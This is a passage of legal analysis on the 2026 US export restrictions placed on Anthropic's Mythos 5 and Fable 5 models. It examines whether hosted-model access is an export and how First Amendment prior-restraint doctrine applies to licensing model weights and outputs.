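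Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June without settling whether it had been entitled to impose them.

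### Whether using a hosted model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights fit export law best because they are the actual technology. But when customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

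Export controls might also cover a model's answers, though less obviously. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If some hacking software is on the control list, an answer explaining how to build it might count as technology, and sending that answer to a user abroad might be an export. That would justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking every answer, including help with a cover letter, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

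Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the letter, rejects the broadest theory, that access itself is an export. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the department had to rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. But users of a hosted model never see its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

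The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If a copy trained on enough answers can do much of what the original can, selling answers might amount to handing over the technology a little at a time.

The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people mostly can't read. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

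This seems right for ordinary users, though the analogy is imperfect. The object-code exclusion concerns releases inside the United States, so it does not help with a user in Shanghai. For that user, the better argument is that only the answers crossed the border. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, which is a reason to restrict bulk use by suspicious customers but a poor reason to cut off everyone. The diffusion rule had addressed distillation by adding the original model's training compute to the copy's total, without restricting access to the original.

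In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules do not cover such use. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote in one chamber does not show what Congress meant in 2018.

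The bureau's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will sell a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule covers the shipment or transfer of physical chips, the bureau does not have to argue that renting them out over the internet is an export. There is no equivalent shipment or transfer when a model never leaves its developer's servers.

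### Covered frontier models

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to signal a gentler approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model", with no compute threshold. Officials develop classified benchmarks of models' abilities in cyberattacks and cyber defence, and the director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to qualify.

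Participation under Trump's 2026 executive order on AI is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

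That sentence limits only what officials can do under the order. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a different law, and it used them on Anthropic within two weeks. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, linked the two in July when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His statement makes it hard to call the review entirely voluntary.

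### How these triggers compare with the secrecy doctrines

Like born secrecy, the compute threshold applies automatically, without an official examining the particular model. But secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act depends on the subject of the information, while the threshold measures only the amount of computation used in training. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover a huge model trained only on novels but not a small one trained on weapons manuals. The separate threshold for biological data in Order 14110 came closest to a test of subject.

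Publishing Restricted Data can be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act, whereas publishing a model's weights ended the diffusion rule's control over them.

The classified benchmarks are closer to the compilation doctrine, since both depend on officials judging what the whole can do or reveal. They also share a practical problem with nuclear secrecy, because a developer that isn't cleared to see the threshold has to ask officials whether its model passes it. Any developer could have worked out for itself whether it had passed 10^26 operations.

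Quist objected to classifying compilations because secrecy is wasted on anything an adversary can put together himself. The diffusion rule's exemption for closed models no better than the best open one closely parallels this objection. Anthropic made much the same argument in June when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The diffusion rule would have made such a comparison legally relevant, at least with published models, but the letter came with no published standard under which the comparison would have counted.

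Export controls are supposed to leave Americans free to use and share a technology among themselves, whereas secrecy law applies to anyone who lacks authorisation. The June letter blurred that difference. It restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so Americans lost access to the models too.

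## First Amendment objections to licensing model weights and outputs

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold federal agencies to the same limit. To defeat a licensing rule for AI models on this ground, a challenger would have to establish three premises:

1. A model's weights, or its answers, are speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. A licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
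3. The government cannot justify the restraint, or has made it broader than it needs to be.

The First Amendment claim also depends on who brings the case. A developer may assert a right to publish weights, a user a right to receive answers, and a researcher a right to study the model. A court could accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

### Source code and model weights

The closest precedents come from a fight over export controls in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share the paper or the source code, and the department refused. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. The government argued that it was regulating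 only what the code could do. The judges answered that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that it is written for people to read as well as for computers to run.

The ruling in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* has no legal force because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and then never decided it. Other courts adopted its logic anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and only incidentally affected its expression. A court could therefore agree with a developer that model weights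 are speech and still uphold a licensing requirement.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that distributing weights does not generally trigger First Amendment protection. On his reading, Bernstein's case established only that code can be speech, and a court still has to ask whether particular code mainly expresses something or mainly does something. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing someone the padlock may be the best way to explain it, but treating it as speech for that reason would make everything speech.

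Rozenshtein also argues that weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the source code of a toy model, but even a skilled engineer can't read the list of numbers that training produces. He compares weights to object code. He considers the reply that weights are a kind of scientific data, and answers that people mostly use them to run a model, not to describe the world.

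The claim that nobody can read weights is probably the weaker half of this argument, because nobody can read a film file either, and the First Amendment protects films. In the similar case of video games, Rozenshtein says that a ban on sales would violate players' rights even though the object code is not itself speech. But unlike a film file, which always plays the same film with content somebody chose, weights produce different answers to different questions, and nobody chose most of those answers in advance. Whether weights resemble a film or a device such as a padlock therefore depends partly on whether the answers are speech.

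Other writers disagree about how much of a model the First Amendment protects. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI licensing might provoke, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a court would apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means.

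Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, though most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more expression than necessary.

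He leaves academic papers and readable source code protected, which covers much of what a researcher wants to publish. A right to obtain the weights for study is harder to establish. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba and held that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. A researcher who already has the weights has a stronger claim, because an order against publishing her findings would restrict an ordinary scientific paper.

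### Whether a model's answers are speech

A model's answers look much more like speech than its weights do, because they are mostly sentences, but it is hard to identify a speaker. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, who also co-wrote *AI "Born Secret"?*, accept that a program has no rights of its own. They are inclined to protect its output anyway, partly because of its creators' rights but mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak.

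Salib argues in the Washington University Law Review that model outputs are not protected speech, because a model can produce ideas that neither its creators nor its users have thought of or endorsed. On this view, a model's answer is no more the company's expression than a child's speech is her parents'. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject.

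Both sides would give users some First Amendment protection, but they differ over how much the government must prove to justify regulation. Salib accepts that the First Amendment applies, though less stringently, when the government regulates things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

The best precedent for users is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing, because of the law's effect on American readers. The readers' rights did not depend on whether the foreign authors had any. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on the same right to receive information regardless of its source. But the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, so the case doesn't settle whether the right covers material that has none.

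Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive. The argument is stronger against a law that dictates a model's opinions than against one that forbids instructions for making nerve gas, which most developers already try to block.

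Courts have said little about these objections. In one case, the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company. In May 2025 the federal judge in Florida hearing the suit wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

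### Prior restraints and the Freedman safeguards

Courts are most suspicious of restrictions imposed before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had closed a scandalous Minneapolis newspaper, but suggested that the government could block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971, the government asked the Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3. The justices did not agree on a single test, but lawyers often cite Justice Stewart's test of whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

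A general warning that a model might help someone carry out an attack does not meet that test. Judge Warren thought the article in *The Progressive* did. He also stressed that a statute passed by Congress authorised the injunction, whereas the government had no such statute to rely on in 1971. No equivalent statute covers AI models.

A licensing system differs from a single injunction, because officials decide many cases and a judge may never see most of them. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court required three safeguards:

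- The censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before a court becomes involved.
- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large park events that lacked the full safeguards, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. A licence that depended only on training compute, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, might qualify for the same treatment because it would apply regardless of the content of the model's outputs. A licence that required officials to read a model's answers and decide which were too dangerous would be harder to defend.

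The withdrawn ruling in Bernstein's case applied *Freedman* directly to export licensing. The panel found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that a rejected applicant had no meaningful way to get judicial review.

### The June 2026 letter against the safeguards

Whether or not models are speech, the letter Lutnick sent Anthropic on 12 June can be compared with the *Freedman* requirements. The letter set no time limit. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, the licence requirement applied "until further notice". The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted only eighteen days, but nothing in the letter required it to be that short. The export rules give officials 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president,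 but that period starts only when the company applies.

Lutnick also put the burden on Anthropic, which had to apply for a licence or face civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that Anthropic disputes the White House's account and says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details about the alleged vulnerability. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four members of Congress asked what criteria would end the restriction, on what timeline, and who would decide. A developer would need all of those answers to challenge the order or comply with it.

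When Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, he noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases, Axios reported. The government obtained that commitment without proving anything to a judge, from a company that would have found it hard to refuse while its main product was offline. The cooperation may still have been sensible.

Court review is also limited. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually rely on when they ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. The export act does not clearly bar constitutional claims, and courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them. A company can also argue that the department exceeded its powers. But both claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that officials ignored the evidence, and neither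 sets a deadline for the judge to rule.

The lack of standards is also a problem whether or not weights are speech, because an official with unlimited discretion can use a licence to punish a company for what it has said. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The digital-rights group EFF called this unconstitutional retaliation and treated the export letter as a continuation of it.

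In August a judge in California found that the Pentagon's label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, finding that the Pentagon's national security concerns were sufficient reason to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about the export letter. The argument that the letter singled out Anthropic also became weaker if the administration soon extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

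### Vagle's case for safeguards in any licensing law

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. A licensing law based on *Freedman* might, for example, give officials 30 days to examine a model. To stop its release after that, they would have to take their evidence to a judge, under seal if necessary, and the judge would have another 30 days to rule.

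One reason for Congress to include the safeguards is that a court may later decide that weights are speech. Without the safeguards, that ruling could bring down the whole licensing system at once, possibly during an emergency. If weights turn out not to be speech, the safeguards will have added some paperwork and a few court hearings, but they would still protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the June letter. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

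The main difficulty with a deadline is that it favours release. If a safety agency misses one, the developer can publish weights that nobody can take back, whereas a film censor's missed deadline in 1965 only let the public see a film. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge extend the period for a specific reason, but routine extensions would recreate the open-ended delay that *Freedman* prohibits. The judge would also have to understand technical evidence from both sides, which is hard, though Judge Warren had to do the same when physicists gave conflicting sworn statements about a hydrogen bomb.

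### Published weights and foreign alternatives

Even a properly designed restraint has to accomplish something, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls on models cannot, because users will go elsewhere. The day after the June letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. On OpenRouter, which directs users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite years of controls on chips.

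Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the letter affected at most the timing and advertising of its release. OpenRouter traffic measures popularity, and people often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. It doesn't show that the Chinese models could match Mythos at finding software flaws, the ability that worried the government. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the chip controls.

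A smaller gap between open and frontier models can still matter. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which calls for the government to abandon export controls that miss their aims, discusses open models roughly matching the frontier within a few quarters. That is little time for a company selling chatbots, but it could be enough for a hospital to repair its software before attackers get a tool for finding the flaws.

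Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between these. A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since a person who downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it. Truth on the Market points instead to the companies that provide access to models, which are often best placed to notice and stop abuse.

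How the existence of alternatives affects the constitutional argument depends on which test a court uses. Under Justice Stewart's test it could be decisive, because disclosure can hardly cause immediate and irreparable damage if anyone can already download an equivalent. Under intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test used in *Corley*, the government needs only an important interest and a rule that serves it without burdening much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used that kind of test to uphold a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices deferred to the government's security concerns and did not require the law to solve the whole problem.

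The June letter's breadth also makes it vulnerable under either test. The government was worried about hacking, but the order also stopped a Canadian lawyer from drafting a contract.

### Exemptions for published and informational material

Two existing rules may let a court avoid the constitutional question. Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance by posting it online. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the EAR's controls. It seems to fit open-weight models better, since anyone can copy and share them. Anthropic gives the public access to Fable 5's answers but not its weights, and a model isn't published just because many people use it.

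The export-control exemption for published information is only a regulation, so the Commerce Department could try to exclude model weights from it. The department has already excluded some encryption software and some files for printing guns. If it excluded weights too, a developer would have to rely on the First Amendment.

The other exemption, the Berman Amendment, comes from sanctions law. It stops the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, reads this as covering only material that already exists. The exemption might therefore cover model weights, which exist before a customer asks for them, but not answers, which are generated on request. But the amendment does not limit the export statute that Lutnick cited.

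### Legion Legaltech v. United States

The only lawsuit known to have directly challenged the June letter came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its software team includes Canadians working in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and Anthropic was not a party to the case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

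Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to block it in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion alleged that the government had gone beyond what the export statute, IEEPA and the APA allow. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. All the claims had weaknesses, including that the export statute largely displaces the APA and that the government had not relied on IEEPA. The strongest claim was probably that the export statute does not cover remote access.

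Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic's models became available again, before a judge had ruled on any part of it. By 31 July its lawyers were discussing the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with *The Progressive*, the dispute ended before an appeals court could decide whether the government had been right. An agency can repeatedly avoid review by withdrawing its orders within weeks, unless a court finds that the same dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a court to review it.

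### How the objections apply to four cases

The First Amendment gives no one the right to break into a company's servers and steal closed model weights, and the government can punish the theft whatever the file contains. A rule requiring secure storage also doesn't restrict the speech of a developer who wants to keep the weights private. A website that innocently received the stolen file and posted it would have a stronger First Amendment argument. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call but had played no part in recording it. But the call was a conversation about a matter of public concern, and a court would have to find weights comparable before giving the website the same protection.

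When a developer wants to post weights openly, a licence requirement raises the constitutional question directly. The developer usually loses if Rozenshtein is right; otherwise, a licence without the *Freedman* safeguards is probably invalid. Before publication, the government can at least argue that a delay would prevent harm. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, a takedown order restricts the developer but has little effect on anyone else. Under section 734.7, published weights currently fall outside the export rules.

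The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, so a foreign user querying a model from Shanghai has no First Amendment claim, though a Canadian student in Boston does. An American company might also claim a right to communicate with foreigners. Americans who lose access because the company can't tell them apart from foreign users have the strongest argument that the restriction burdens people it wasn't meant to reach. Still, a challenger would do better to argue first that the statute doesn't cover the query, since a court that found no export would not need to decide whether anything was speech.

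**One hazardous answer.** Suppose a model finds a new way to break a widely used cipher and a user asks for the method. Of the four cases, this one is closest to ordinary speech, but it also gives the government the best reason to intervene. Officials could describe the damage, show that nobody has published the method, and ask a judge to forbid only that disclosure until people have replaced the cipher. But this works only if officials see the answer before the user does. An automatic rule would have to define a category of forbidden answers in advance, and a category broad enough to include the new attack would probably also include answers to a student's question about how the old ones worked.
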